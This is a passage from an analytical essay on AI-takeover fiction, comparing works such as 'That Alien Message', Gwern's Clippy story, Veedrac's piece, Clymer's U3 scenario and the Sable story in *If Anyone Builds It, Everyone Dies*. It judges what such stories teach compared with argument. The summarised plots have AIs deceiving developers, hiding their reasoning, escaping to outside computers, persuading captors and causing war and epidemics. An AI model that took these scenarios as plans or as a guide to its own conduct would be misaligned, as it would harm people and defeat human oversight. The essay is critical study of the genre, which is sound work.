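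Aegeus, who complained that such stories leave out the middle, also wondered whether writers do this on purpose. If a story reveals one escape plan, readers may decide they would never fall for it and overlook the plans nobody has thought of. Aegeus didn't much like this excuse. Harris replied that he might have misread the original comment as a question about an earlier stage, while Aegeus seemed to want to know what happens after an AI has more or less free rein over the internet.

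The stories cover some parts of a takeover in more detail than others. Gwern spends most of his story on how an AI gets control of computers and hardly any on how it gets factories. Harris explains why companies would build such an AI, while Gwern attributes its creation to a single careless researcher.

Andrew Critch's "What Multipolar Failure Looks Like" (March 2021) has no decisive moment. Companies automate their management, first in a few industries and then in most, because automated firms outcompete the others. These automated firms increasingly trade with one another, and people can no longer tell whether this activity is good for them. By the time it is clearly using up resources that humans need to live, nobody can stop it. The machines take over without escaping or deceiving anyone, and each does roughly what its company built it to do.

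### A tool with no wishes

In *Optimality is the tiger, and agents are its teeth* (2022), the pseudonymous writer Veedrac addresses the reader as "you", someone who has built a text predictor and taken care to make it safe. The predictor has better intuition than any human who has ever lived, but each time it runs, it can do only about as much thinking as a person does in ten seconds. It has no wants, no memory from one use to the next, and no knowledge of where it is or whom it works for. Veedrac then invites readers to decide which of these safeguards will fail.

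In one story, a user needs a lot of paperclips by the next day. The model suggests buying them online, and the user asks for a better way. The model replies with a short program that would ask it for a list of ideas, ask it again for code to carry out each idea, and run all the code. The model has no secret plan. It offers the program because it was trained to give good answers, and a program that tries many approaches at once is a good answer.

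In Veedrac's story, you have read about AI safety, so you don't run the program. Veedrac then describes what could have happened if you had. The program might have crashed, or it might have sent thousands of emails and ordered paperclips a dozen times. In the worst case, the many copies of the model are poorly coordinated, and one of them outputs a suggestion to fix this by keeping track of the remaining time. Another rewrites the main program to do this. Copies spread across the local computers, mostly duplicating each other's work, until one branch starts to record its results in a database. That branch becomes better organised than the rest and shuts them down. The underlying model is no smarter than before, but the system around it is now improving itself.

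The program Veedrac prints misspells a variable name, so every request for code would leave out the idea the code was supposed to implement. This is presumably a mistake, though it is consistent with the version in which the program fails.

Veedrac argues that the danger comes from a model being very good at finding whatever works. An agent (a system that pursues a goal over time) is only the most convenient thing for such a search to find. Forbidding the model to call itself doesn't help much, because it can recommend a program that calls a different model. If you ask only for advice about a paperclip factory, it may help you invent self-replicating nanotechnology. If you restrict it to ordinary technology, it may improve computers so much that somebody else builds a dangerous AI.

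One commenter agreed that optimisation was dangerous but thought most optimised results were harmless. The commenter's example was measuring a piece of wood to the nearest atom, which might require dangerous abilities but produces only a number on a piece of paper. Veedrac answered that a measurement is safe because it has so little room to be anything unexpected, whereas a baseball optimised hard enough for speed would end the world. The baseball example is silly, but the distinction is useful because it ties the risk to how many different kinds of answer a question allows.

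A harsher critic said the piece read "more like a story than an argument" and seemed to have started from a vague intuition. The critic rejected the claim that a system's power to optimise is separate from its agency, and argued that in practice an agent has to keep thinking as it acts rather than carry out a finished plan, so the two abilities develop together. Veedrac replied that the model in the story does produce its actions one step at a time, and that being able to think of a good next action is still different from wanting to take it. The critic admitted to not having read the piece very carefully, but stood by the objection.

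Later events support Veedrac on the separation and the critic on how much it matters. In 2023 programmers released Auto-GPT, which had GPT-4 set itself tasks and call itself repeatedly, much as Veedrac describes. The loop was easy to build around a model that had no lasting goals, but it tended to go in circles or lose track of its task because GPT-4 was not good at acting over long periods. Agents have since become much more capable, mainly because companies wanted them and trained models specifically for such work, rather than by accident from a question about paperclips, as in Veedrac's story.

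The decision that protects "you" in the story hasn't lasted either. Another commenter joked in 2022 that people were already connecting GPT-3 to their command lines, and that someone would soon build a tool to run its code at the press of a button. Veedrac thought GPT-3 was far too weak to make this risky. Many programmers now let an AI write and run code all day, with varying supervision.

### Takeovers inside an AI company

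Joshua Clymer's "How AI Takeover Might Happen in 2 Years" (7 February 2025) is set in the AI industry of its time. Clymer, an AI safety researcher, begins in his own voice, then tells the story of U3, a model built by a fictional company called OpenEye. U3 does more and more of the company's research, and its makers can no longer follow its reasoning. They have reasons to worry, but they carry on because they have competitors. U3 secretly takes control of the computers it runs on and copies itself to computers outside the company. It later helps provoke a war between the United States and China. Engineered diseases kill most of the survivors, and U3 keeps a small number of people alive.

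On the forum's list of *AI Risk Concrete Stories*, Clymer's piece has 426 points from readers' votes, just ahead of Gwern's with 419. It may be popular partly because readers have to accept so little at the start. Gwern's story depends on a lucky breakthrough in HQU's training run, which nobody is watching. In Clymer's, U3 is a leading company's best model, and its developers watch it closely but cannot read its reasoning.

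Yudkowsky returned to the form in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (September 2025), written with Nate Soares, the president of MIRI. Most of the book is argument, but the middle part tells the story of Sable, an AI owned by a company called Galvanic. Sable has long-term memory, thinks better the more machines it runs on at once, and does most of its reasoning in a numerical form that people can't read. Before releasing Sable, Galvanic runs it on an enormous number of chips to work on famous unsolved math problems. During this run, Sable works out that its aims differ from the company's and starts preparing to pursue its own.

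Unlike Clippy, Sable puts off building a much smarter successor because it can't be sure that a smarter AI would share its goals. Instead, it escapes, earns and steals money, and works through people who don't know what they are working for. It then causes an epidemic that leaves the world short of workers and desperate for medical help. People turn to AI for labor and medical help, and build the computers and robots that Sable needs. Sable makes itself superintelligent only after this, and humanity dies as Sable's industry makes the Earth uninhabitable.

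Clara Collier reviewed the book for Asterisk and thought it relied on a sudden jump in AI ability that Yudkowsky and Soares did little to defend. They argue that humanity will get only one attempt at aligning a superintelligence. Collier replied that if AI improves gradually, people will have many weaker systems to learn from, much as titotal had said about "That Alien Message". Max Harms, a researcher at MIRI, defended the book, replying that gradual progress doesn't remove the problem. He argued that at some point there will be a first AI that could win if it tried, and nobody can safely test beforehand whether the methods that worked on weaker systems will work on it.

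Sable's story partly supports each of them. Sable reaches a winning position without becoming superintelligent, so a takeover doesn't need an intelligence explosion. But it can make its first moves only because one overnight run makes it much more capable than anything Galvanic has tested. If its abilities had grown over a year of ordinary use, Galvanic might have caught a less capable version attempting something similar.

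*AI 2027*, from the same year, also has a fictional company and a model whose reasoning people cannot read, but it was meant as a forecast. In the podcast episode *2027 Intelligence Explosion*, its writers say they wanted to fill in the missing steps between today's chatbots and superintelligence, and to make each step feel earned, as in fiction. They add that the hard part is that "we also want to be right".

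Writers have also begun to give the central role back to a human. In "How an AI company CEO could quietly take over the world" (October 2025), which appears on the same LessWrong list as Clymer's story, Alex Kastner imagines the head of an AI company using its models to seize power. The AI serves somebody, so this isn't an AI takeover in the usual sense. It suggests that a company could solve the problem in most of these stories, getting an AI to do what its makers want, and still help one man rule everyone else.

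### From 2008 to 2025

| Story | How long the takeover lasts | Setting | Kind of mind | How it wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "That Alien Message" (2008) | Three days for the aliens | A simulated universe | A civilisation of human geniuses | Persuasion and molecular machines |
| "Failed Utopia #4-2" (2009) | About three hours | A cell on Mars | A genie that understands people and keeps its rules | Overwhelming ability, unexplained |
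| *Friendship Is Optimal* (2012) | Years | An online game | A friendly character with a fixed goal | Consent that it has arranged |
| *AI takeoff story* (2021) | Slow progress, then a sudden end | Competing companies | Large, simple neural networks | Nanotechnology |
| The Clippy story (2022) | About a month | A technology company | A network that seeks reward and thinks it is Clippy | Stolen computers, then weapons |
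| *Optimality is the tiger* (2022) | Minutes, if you run the program | One user's computer | A text predictor that wants nothing | Programs that keep calling the model |
| "How AI Takeover Might Happen in 2 Years" (2025) | Two years | A leading AI company | A model whose reasoning people can't follow | War and disease |
| Sable (2025) | Months at least | A leading AI company | A model that thinks in numbers and distrusts its successors | Human dependence on AI |

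The takeovers have generally become slower, although Veedrac's could take only a few hours. In 2009, Yudkowsky could have his AI take over in three hours because he didn't have to explain what it did in that time. Once writers started to explain how an AI would get money, computers and workers, they had to allow time for each.

The minds in these stories have changed more than the speeds. In 2008 and 2009, Yudkowsky used people and a genie, whose thoughts any reader could follow. CelestAI has a goal that its maker typed in. From 2021 onwards, the AI is usually a trained network whose goals nobody chose, and in both of the 2025 company stories the developers have also lost the ability to read its reasoning. That loss matters a great deal to the plot because a model that had to reason in plain English would have more trouble planning a takeover while the company was reading its reasoning.

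Readers of the Clippy story expected a shortage of workers to stop the AI. Sable also avoids this shortage by getting people to build the machines that will replace them. They do it willingly because Sable is useful. This takes longer than a month and needs no molecular machines until very late. It also gives people far more time to notice, so the story depends less on physics and more on whether governments and companies would keep handing over work to an AI they didn't fully understand.

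## What did the stories convey that argument had not?

Yudkowsky explained fast minds first in an argument and then in a story. The argument is in his chapter for *Global Catastrophic Risks*, where he imagines an AI that thinks a million times faster than a person (Yudkowsky, 2008). He gives it 19,500 years of thought in a week (the exact figure is nearer 19,200). He warns readers that the AI "runs on a different timescale than you do" and that they will have lost before they finish thinking that they should act. In the story, *That Alien Message*, the fast minds describe the gap themselves, and the three alien days their escape takes are "Half a billion years, for us."

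| | The 2008 chapter | "That Alien Message" |
|---|---|---|
| Speed-up | A million | About 60 billion |
| Time for the slow side | One week | Three days |
| Time for the fast side | About 19,000 years | Half a billion years |
| Who speaks | An essayist, about "the AI" | The fast minds, as "we" |
| The reader's side | The slow side, as "you" | The fast side, once "we" begins |
| Reasons to expect the speed-up | Nerve signals are far slower than light | None |

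The chapter and the story differ most in their pronouns. The chapter's readers are about to lose to something they can't follow, but by the end of the story they are on the winning side and have waited a very long time for the other side to do anything. Yudkowsky shows the captives' impatience in small phrases. The aliens finally "get around to" explaining how to reply after a million years, and the captives read alien physics papers "bit by slow bit". He shows their contempt just as briefly, calling the aliens "awkward children" and the one who unknowingly helps with the escape an "unsuspecting schmuck". A reader who then realises that the aliens stand for AI developers has already shared the captives' low opinion of them.

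The chapter could have stated that a fast mind would find people tedious, but it would not have made readers feel that way themselves. Even so, Yudkowsky shows little of the captives' experience. He covers a million years in a sentence and never follows an individual captive through the wait.

The story also gives no reason to expect such a speed-up. In the chapter, Yudkowsky notes that signals in the fastest nerve fibres travel at about 150 metres a second, half a millionth of the speed of light, so much faster thought seems physically possible. People have disputed that argument. In the story he sets the ratio himself, at 60,000 times the chapter's figure.

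### Making the familiar strange

In his preface to *It Looks Like You're Trying To Take Over The World*, Gwern says he wants to "defamiliarize" the machine learning of 2022. The idea comes from the Russian critic Viktor Shklovsky, who argued in 1917 that habit stops people from noticing what is in front of them, and that art can make them see it again by describing it as if for the first time. One of his examples was a Tolstoy story told by a horse, who can't understand what people mean when they call an animal or a piece of land "mine".

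In "That Alien Message", Yudkowsky presents an ordinary video feed with its pixels turned into flickering stars and its colour channels into groups of eight bits. Few readers recognise the feed until he reveals it, so they follow the decoding without the knowledge that normally makes a picture look obvious.

Gwern had a harder task, because many of his readers worked with the technology every day. In the discussion under *It Looks Like You're Trying To Take Over The World*, he said he planned for people to read the story twice. They would first read it without links and dismiss one detail after another as made-up technobabble, then reread it with links and discover that many of the details came from real papers. He admitted that he might be greatly overestimating how many people would do this, and another commenter guessed that ten people would skim the story for every one who read it twice.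 Gwern settled on a display mode that hides the links until the reader reaches the end of the page.

The plan relies on fiction for only part of its effect. The story makes a research result look absurd, and the link then shows that somebody published it. One reader who follows the field reported "mild existential terror" at the number of links and at finding they led to real examples. The links caused at least part of that reaction, and an essay could have used the same ones.

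Other devices depend more on storytelling. The headings in Gwern's story run from "1 Second" to "1 Century", but nearly all the text falls within the first week, about one five-thousandth of that span. Three of the later headings are empty, where readers would usually expect to see a historic change play out, and from this they can infer how the story ended for humans.

Gwern uses the researcher who started the run to show events on a human timescale. He sleeps through the escape, waking once with a vague worry that he has mistyped a setting. On Sunday he learns that a thief has wiped out his cryptocurrency, but a conference has accepted his paper, so he counts it as a mixed day. On Monday he argues online about whether the United States should intervene in Portugal, and is annoyed that even his husband sees some merit in the other side. He doesn't know that Clippy is the thief, or that its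 copies are stirring up quarrels like this one, and after Monday Gwern never mentions him again. A timeline of the same events could not easily show how normal the week felt to somebody at the centre of it.

Gwern also changes the AI's name. He first asks in a bracket whether HQU is now Clippy, goes back to "HQU" for a paragraph, and switches to "Clippy" in the sentence where it escapes. Yitz, who later proposed filling the web with friendly stories, found the slow shift "delightfully chilling". The shift works because the narrator starts to use the name the machine suspects is its own, so the reader accepts HQU's delusion without being asked to. Once the program is running on a billion devices, Gwern calls it "Clippæ" and uses both singular and plural verbs with it. Readers can't tell whether they are following one mind or many, and there may be no answer.

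Near the end, the narrator solemnly assures readers that Clippy2 has no real thoughts and only "fake-plans", "fake-learns" and takes "fake-actions", then adds in parentheses, "The deaths, however, are real." One attentive reader couldn't tell whether Gwern was mocking this view or holding it. Gwern replied that he was mocking people who say that deep learning is "just" something or can never "really" do something else. He argued that if a system without consciousness can still design proteins or fly fleets of drones, its lack of consciousness doesn't matter for safety. His reply takes a few sentences and is clearer than the passage it explains, though the joke is more memorable.

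### Writing a mind cleverer than its author

In the 1960s Vernor Vinge sold a story about a chimpanzee with artificially boosted intelligence, then proposed one about a human with the same advantage. The editor John W. Campbell answered that neither Vinge nor anyone else could write it. To know exactly what a much cleverer character would do next, an author would have to be that clever. Yudkowsky ran into the same limit in his chapter, where he wrote "I don't know. I'm not that smart" about the better plans an AI might find.

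There are partial solutions. A writer can spend a month on a decision that a character makes in a second, or predict a result without knowing the steps, just as a beginner can predict losing to a chess champion without being able to name the winning moves. But the beginner's confidence is based on a record of real games. In fiction the author decides who wins, so a plan that would fail in reality can succeed in the story.

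Yudkowsky mostly avoids the problem by giving his captives more time and more geniuses instead of a better kind of mind. A bright reader can follow each step of the decoding. When the captives do something he can't demonstrate, he omits the details. They "oh-so-carefully persuade" the aliens to grant internet access, but he doesn't include what they say. He has also never explained how he won his conversations while playing a boxed AI.

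Gwern takes many of Clippy's ideas from published research, so hundreds of scientists have done part of the thinking for him. He also makes Clippy's opponents careless and lets Clippy make a serious mistake, which lowers the standard he has to meet. Once Clippy has built Clippy2, the story's superintelligence, he shows much less reasoning. He gives Clippy2's reason for launching the missiles, a doubt any reader could have, but otherwise he mostly reports that it already knows what to do: "It doesn't feel hard—just obvious." This is honest about the limit, but it means that the story shows few of the superintelligence's thoughts.

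### Are the minds alien?

In his chapter, Yudkowsky quotes Vinge's warning that superhuman intelligence would be more than a faster human mind. Vinge asked whether a dog's mind, run at very high speed for a thousand years, would ever arrive at a human insight. Yudkowsky thought the gap between species was probably the nearest comparison for AI, but that it "does not lend itself to making up detailed stories." The captives in his story "That Alien Message" are instead people with high IQs and plenty of time, which Vinge would call faster human minds.

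The captives who stand for the AI in "That Alien Message" are human, which makes them the least alien minds in the story. They worry about their safety, look down on slower minds and measure genius in Einsteins. Even the tentacled aliens mostly resemble a slow research team. One commenter objected that ancient peoples pictured gods as giant humans in the sky, and that people who fear superior minds still picture "a giant human, mind-wise." The commenter also doubted that intelligence was a single thing, and imagined a world without wheels whose inhabitants worry that an Artificial Runner will outrun everyone and replace them. Someone replied that intelligence helps in building greater intelligence, whereas running faster doesn't help anyone build a faster runner. This answers the runner analogy but doesn't address the complaint that the captives are human.

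Making the faster side human let Yudkowsky show what it is like to be on that side, since readers can only take up a viewpoint they are able to share. It also meant he could not show what an AI would want. The captives' wish to escape seems natural because most people would want to escape. Readers who assume an AI would want the same need a separate reason, such as instrumental convergence, which the story does not give.

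Clippy is stranger, but not consistently. It weighs odds, pities its earlier self and "simulates that it would internally smile in satisfaction". The prose is full of memes and film quotations, which suits a mind made out of internet text. Gwern attributes one of them to a language model inside Clippy that "inanely notes" a joke while the rest of the system is breaking into computers. This is perhaps the most alien moment in either story, because a person who made that joke would be amused by it, and nothing suggests that Clippy is.

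### Could non-fiction do the same?

An essay can show how the world would look to a much faster mind without using a plot. *Subjective Relativity, Time Dilation and Divergence*, a forum essay, describes a mind running a million times faster than ours, which would live through a year about every thirty seconds. To such a mind, watching a person walk to work would be like watching grass grow. This comparison conveys much of what "That Alien Message" says about speed, and the essay also explains which kind of hardware might make such speed possible.

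Andrew Critch, who wrote "What Multipolar Failure Looks Like", came to prefer a film clip to a story. In *Slow motion videos as AI risk intuition pumps*, Critch (2022) says that over about 12 years of explaining AI risk, he often met people who wanted a single account of how things could go wrong. When he gave one, they thought of a way to prevent that particular disaster and went back to believing there was no risk, so he had to keep supplying new stories. Instead, he started showing people a slow-motion film of a railway platform and asking them to imagine AI systems that think and act 10 million times faster than humans and see humans much as humans see plants.

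Critch tried the comparison on about 30 people and showed the film to about half of them. He reported that everyone seemed more thoughtful afterwards, and that those who saw the film spent considerably longer coming up with their own ideas about what could go wrong. This is closer to a test than anything we have for the stories. But Critch led the conversations and judged the results himself, and he doesn't say how he chose who would see the film.

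The film also understates his claim. One commenter worked out from the frame rates that it slows the scene about 26 times, when a ratio of 10 million to one would require almost 400,000 times more. At that ratio, one second would take nearly four months to watch, and a 30-second clip would cover three millionths of a second and look like a still photograph. Prose doesn't have this limit, because "a million years later" is as easy to write as "an hour later".

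Other commenters worried about what viewers would take away. One thought the film would encourage people to imagine AIs as human but faster, and preferred examples of a machine categorizing the world differently from people. Another objected that fast thought doesn't make physical things happen quickly. For example, moving a drone 100 times faster takes about 10,000 times the energy, because energy rises with the square of speed. "That Alien Message" is the better guide on this point, because Yudkowsky builds the delay into the plot and his captives spend most of the three days waiting for slow laboratories.

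Critch's clip didn't remove the demand for stories either. The commenter who raised the physical limits also asked for at least one concrete thing a fast AI could do that a human could not. Someone replied with a scenario in which the AI talks to thousands of people at once and hires some of them, and others added to it. People who accept that a machine could think quickly still want to know what would happen next, and the answers tend to be brief stories.

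Argument can also be tested in ways that a story or a film cannot. In *New report*, a forum post introducing his 2013 paper on the economics of an intelligence explosion, Yudkowsky proposes that the growth of human ancestors' brains is evidence that larger brains brought increasing returns in evolutionary fitness, probably because the brain's wiring had improved. Biologists can check that claim against fossils and economists can model it, as he hoped they would, but nobody could do the same with the captives' impatience.

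### Knowledge, understanding or familiarity?

Philosophers disagree about what an invented case can teach. John Norton, a philosopher of science, holds that thought experiments are arguments in picturesque form. Anyone who wants to know what one proves should write out the premises and see what follows. Applied to "That Alien Message", his method gives something like this:

1. A captive mind thinks far faster than its captors.
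2. It wants something they would refuse.
3. They rely on noticing trouble and then reacting.
4. So it can probably finish before they react.

This is a reasonable argument, and it doesn't depend on the story's stars or tentacles. At a speed-up of only a million, captors who hesitate for an hour give the captive 114 years. But the story gives no reason to think the first two premises hold for a real AI. The same method yields a smaller but sounder point from the Clippy story, that an average over thousands of tasks can rise smoothly while one ability jumps. Norton would credit the stories with these arguments and treat the rest as decoration.

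Tamar Gendler, in a 1998 paper on Galileo's thought experiments, argued that this leaves something out. Thinking through a particular case can reveal beliefs that people have never put into words and show them that those beliefs conflict. Some readers of "That Alien Message" may have believed that a boxed AI is safe, but also that they themselves would get out of a box run by fools. A list of premises might never have led them to compare the two beliefs.

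Catherine Elgin offers the most favourable account of fiction. Her central idea is exemplification, in which something has a feature and also draws attention to it. A tailor's swatch has a size and an age, but it serves as a sample only of colour, pattern and texture. Elgin argues that a work of fiction can also exemplify features, and that people who have seen a feature clearly in an invented case are better at recognising it in real ones. They gain understanding, which doesn't require the events to be true.

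On Elgin's view, "That Alien Message" is a sample of what a large difference in speed does to the relation between two parties, and the researcher's week is a sample of how little a disaster might disturb someone's routine. Both are useful to recognise. But a swatch is a good guide to a cloth because it was cut from that cloth, and Clippy did not come from a real training run. Readers can learn from the story what a certain kind of failure would look like, but they need other evidence to find out whether real systems resemble Clippy.

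Gregory Currie, in *Imagining and Knowing* (2020), is much more doubtful that fiction teaches. He thinks people have too readily assumed it does, with little evidence beyond their own sense of having learned something. Unlike scientists, novelists mostly don't work within institutions that check their claims, and the qualities that make a story absorbing can also make its mistakes harder to notice. One of the first commenters on "That Alien Message" made a cruder version of the complaint, summing up the story's lesson as a danger to fear "because a sci-fi metaphor on a web site said so". Another asked for a proof of concept, and suggested giving three frames of a falling ball to a limited version of Solomonoff induction to see whether anything like modern physics came out.

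Currie's point about checking applies less to these stories than to most fiction. Yudkowsky and Gwern published theirs where physicists, programmers and a cryptography researcher could dispute the details, and many did. But the corrections are in the comments and later essays, so people who read only the story don't see them. Currie's point about feeling applies fully, because a story can make a superintelligence easier to imagine without giving the reader any more reason to expect one. In the discussion of Critch's film, one person said science fiction had improved people's judgement by making it easy to picture an AI that makes decisions in milliseconds. That may be true, but science fiction would make such an AI just as easy to picture if the idea were wrong.

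A commenter on *That Alien Message The Animation* (2024), the forum post that presents the film's script, suggested that good reasoners carry a model of the world that they have tested against many stories and that still works when a new situation resembles none of them. Poor reasoners, in the commenter's view, carry "a little bag of stories" and act as if the closest match were happening again. By that standard, the two takeover stories are more useful together, because a model that fits both the captives and Clippy can't depend on details peculiar to either.

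### Evidence of influence

Some readers said at the time that the stories had changed how they thought. One reader of "That Alien Message", who had already read a lot of Yudkowsky's work on AI safety, wrote, "I've never seen anything as convincing as the last two posts." The other post was presumably "Einstein's Speed", an ordinary essay from the day before, so the reader was praising argument as well as fiction. Another reader, who had already agreed with Yudkowsky about boxed AI, said the story "clarified it", which is the kind of benefit Elgin describes rather than a change of mind.

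The Clippy story drew similar comments. One reader called it "clearly a very influential post", but didn't say whom it had influenced, and found it useful for working out how to think about the path to advanced AI. Another thanked Gwern for helping them understand why so many clever people wanted to think more like machines.

Links give a rough measure of how long a story stays in use. More than 150 later posts and comments link to "That Alien Message", the most recent from May 2026. They include a 2023 question asking for good depictions of speed mismatches between AI systems and humans, and a December 2025 introduction to AI alignment. But the total also includes titotal's rebuttal, about ten of Yudkowsky's own posts, and about ten threads welcoming new members to LessWrong, which probably repeat a standard reading list. A link shows that someone thought of the story but not whether it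 persuaded anyone.

The people who left comments had chosen to read a blog about reasoning and AI, and many already shared the author's concerns. Readers who were bored or unconvinced had little reason to comment. Neither the testimony nor the links can replace a direct comparison of story and argument. Yudkowsky's chapter and his story would suit such a test, because he makes much the same claim in both. Researchers could give one group the chapter and another the story, then ask both groups some weeks later what they remember and what they now expect.

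## How did readers treat the details, and can detail mislead?

Some readers of *It Looks Like You're Trying To Take Over The World* checked its details as factual claims. LGS followed the link behind the words "à la MuZero" and objected that the paper did not support Gwern's point. LGS said the link later led to Gwern's own page on MuZero, which collects many papers without making clear which one supports the point. nostalgebraist also took the references seriously, but complained that they didn't form a coherent structure and that some, such as the one on grokking, played no part in the plot.

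The cryptography researcher who objected to the floating-point numbers used the alleged mistakes to judge how far to trust Gwern on neural networks. The researcher accepted that none of them settled whether a hard takeoff was possible.

Early in the story, the MoogleBook researcher guesses from a reviewer's "Engrish" that the reviewer is Chinese. The critic objected that the word applied only to Japanese speakers, but conceded after Gwern cited dictionaries that define it more broadly. Gwern complained that a spot check is useless if the person doing it doesn't check.

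The floating-point example was better, but it concerned a peripheral part of the story. It is good evidence that Gwern didn't consult a cryptographer, but weaker evidence that he misread papers about neural networks, a subject he had written about at length. LGS and nostalgebraist challenged him on neural networks, so their objections are more useful for judging the central part of the story.

Other readers treated the plot as a forecast, or nearly as one. One reader who tries to follow machine learning thought it "a scenario worth considering" that business as usual might continue for a decade until an AI suddenly began to act like an agent, and thought every link showed the plan was feasible. Yitz went further and looked for a remedy in friendly takeoff stories, which might give an AI a better character to identify with. Davidmanheim accused Yitz of reasoning from fictional evidence, which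 means treating an invented event as if it had happened. He thought the story showed only that nearly every objection to AI becoming unsafe fails, not that AI was likely to fail in this way. Yitz replied that the remedy was for a world where the story's premises held, and that real events might go differently.

Some readers treated the details as only illustration. When somebody asked for a summary, PoignardAzur wrote five sentences that didn't mention scaling, meta-learning or any research paper. The summary begins with a network that "becomes sentient" by luck, although Gwern thinks consciousness is irrelevant to the danger. The person who asked found it very helpful. Wrong links, even if they were half the total, wouldn't matter to someone who wants only the outline, but that reader also misses the evidence Gwern collected.

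### The dispute over the links

A commenter called Jiro described the links as a Gish gallop, a debating tactic in which a speaker makes so many weak points that nobody has time to answer them all, but didn't identify a faulty link. habryka, who helps run LessWrong, asked whether any of the linked articles failed to support the story, and added that giving references for a story's implicit arguments was much better than giving none. LGS repeated the charge, saying that many of the links didn't support the claims attached to them, and gave the MuZero link as an example.

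Another reader objected to calling Gwern's links a Gish gallop. In a Gish gallop, this reader wrote, a speaker makes separate arguments for the same conclusion and moves on to the next when an opponent refutes one, whereas Gwern's links support successive steps of one argument. The reader added that a complicated argument needs a lot of support, and if people treat that support as a trick, only simple arguments will be acceptable.

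This is a good answer to the charge, but it makes each link more important. Refuting one point in a gallop leaves the others intact. If the defence is right and the story is a single argument, a critic needs to refute only one link, provided that the plot depends on it and nothing else could replace it. The MuZero link doesn't meet that condition, because Clippy soon has enough computers to search explicitly.

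Rob Bensinger, who works at MIRI, said he would have welcomed a critic who opened the first three references, said what was wrong with each, and concluded that the rest of the scenario would probably fail in the same way. He thought such a critic could fairly call the story's realism a "dishonest magic trick" and say that plain technobabble would have been better, since nobody would mistake it for a coherent account.

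If a reader checked three random links and all of them failed, that would suggest bad links were common, because it would happen only once in a thousand tries if a tenth of the links were bad. Three good links are much weaker evidence of reliability, since a reader would still find them about half the time if a fifth of the links were bad (0.8³ = 0.51). LGS reported one bad link without saying how many others had passed, so nobody can estimate the overall share from that comment.

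Few readers will check even three of the links in Gwern's story. In *Clippy²*, a post on the discussion site Scanalyst, a reader estimated that the story takes less than half an hour to read but that reading everything it links to would probably take weeks. People who listen to the 65-minute audio version have no links to follow. Most people therefore have to trust the author about the details, whether or not he is sincere.

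Gwern planned for the story to be read twice. He wanted first-time readers to think it was "made up technobabble gish galloping", the same charge Jiro made, so that the sources would surprise them. He considered printing the text twice or setting the two versions side by side, then settled on a mode that hides the links. He rejected a simple button because first-time readers almost never use a feature they have to switch on. Readers can still reveal a link early by hovering over it. One reader later reported using the mode exactly as he intended.

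Readers may be surprised to learn that Gwern did not invent a detail, but that doesn't show the detail could do what it does in the plot. A real paper about networks that suddenly improve can make HQU's sudden improvement feel documented, though nobody has observed a network do what HQU does. The *Clippy²* post shows how much this impression can mislead a reader. Its author wrote that the story assumes no software or computing power that doesn't already exist, but HQU runs on a tenth generation of Google's AI chips, when Google had reached its fourth, and Clippy later invents a training method that no human knows.

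### What a label commits an author to

During the argument, habryka called Jiro's suspicion "plausible". Bensinger took this to mean it was probably true, but habryka had meant a chance of about 1 per cent. Bensinger normally reserved the word for things with at least a 10 per cent chance, while other readers applied it to anything they couldn't immediately rule out. Readers also disagreed about whether "plausible" was stronger or weaker than "possible".

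In Bensinger's best example, whether a draw from an urn is plausible depends on how likely the alternatives are. If the urn holds a hundred numbered balls, drawing number 23 is plausible because no other number is more likely. If it holds 33 cyan balls, 33 magenta, 33 yellow and one black, drawing the black one also has a 1 per cent chance, but it is not plausible because every other colour is more likely.

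The same ambiguity affects any story that its author or promoter calls plausible. Cognitive Revolution's *Blueprint for AI Armageddon*, a podcast episode with an AI-narrated version of Joshua Clymer's "How AI Takeover Might Happen in 2 Years", describes the scenario as "fictional yet plausible". Clymer's scenario may be as likely as any of thousands of equally detailed futures, but it may be much less likely than a broad outcome such as "people stay in control for the next two years". Listeners cannot tell from the word "plausible" which comparison the speaker means.

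Clymer's own introduction is more careful. He says that the story isn't a prediction and that he doesn't expect progress to be so fast or so hard to control. He also says that it isn't pure fantasy, since he chose it from the worst futures he finds plausible. He therefore has to defend each step as possible, but not the dates. Readers can also tell that the sample is biased, because he went looking for bad outcomes. But they see the title first, and it contains a number of years.

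Gwern describes *It Looks Like You're Trying To Take Over The World* as "grounded in" the machine learning research literature. His sources must therefore be real and support the steps he cites them for, so LGS's check was a fair test of that description. Gwern can call the story grounded without claiming that its plot is likely. He makes a stronger claim in the preface, that the takeoff uses "solely known" kinds of network and scaling effects, which would be false if it relied on even one unknown mechanism.

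*AI 2027* describes its scenario as a "best guess" based on trends, war games, expert feedback and earlier forecasts. If events go differently, that counts against *AI 2027*, but it would not count against Clymer. Even a best guess can be very unlikely when the futures are detailed. If a forecaster divides the future into a thousand paths and gives the likeliest one a 2 per cent chance, the others average about 0.1 per cent each, but the likeliest path still has a 98 per cent chance of being wrong.

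Yudkowsky doesn't give "That Alien Message" such a label. He admits to one convenient assumption and states his moral in an essay inside the story, so readers can treat the essay's claims as his own. They have less basis for doing this with the plot, because he never says which parts of it he would defend.

### Warnings from the writers themselves

Bostrom had warned about the influence of fiction in *Existential Risks* (2002), a paper on dangers that could destroy humanity or permanently ruin its prospects. He wrote that if films, television and novels shape people's sense of which futures are realistic, people will overestimate how likely the futures that make good stories are, which he called "good-story bias". His example was the lack of films in which humanity suddenly goes extinct without warning. Such an extinction may be much more probable than a robot invasion that heroes manage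 to defeat, but it would be dull to watch.

Bostrom suggested correcting for the bias by giving more weight to boring possibilities and less to dramatic ones. He thought this might raise the estimated total risk as well as redistribute it, since extinction makes a poor story. But he presented the bias as a hypothesis and called the evidence on how people misjudge risk ambiguous.

Bostrom's criticism applies only partly to the Clippy story. Nobody fights back successfully, the researcher who started the takeover disappears from view, and the final chapters are blank. But Gwern still includes a rival AI, a drone attack and a warning that managers ignore. Critch's story, in which automated companies gradually stop serving anyone, is closer to the kind of future Bostrom thought people overlook. It is also much less famous, as we would expect if his hypothesis were right, though there are other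 possible reasons.

Yudkowsky wrote two essays on the problem in the autumn of 2007. In *The Logical Fallacy of Generalization from Fictional Evidence*, published that October, he complained that more than half the time he brought up advanced AI, people answered with *The Terminator* or *The Matrix*. He said they treated the films like history even though they didn't believe them, asking whether a very smart AI hadn't "led to" nuclear war, as if this had happened on a planet near Alpha Centauri.

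He argued that even a diligent science fiction writer can't give a rational forecast in a story, because stories don't contain probability distributions. To show what a story with them would look like, he wrote a parody in which the hero boards an alien ship carrying a titanium sword with 30 per cent probability, a crowbar with 20 per cent and a black disc from Stonehenge with 45 per cent. A character may be ignorant, but the author has to choose one weapon, and readers receive dozens of such choices together.

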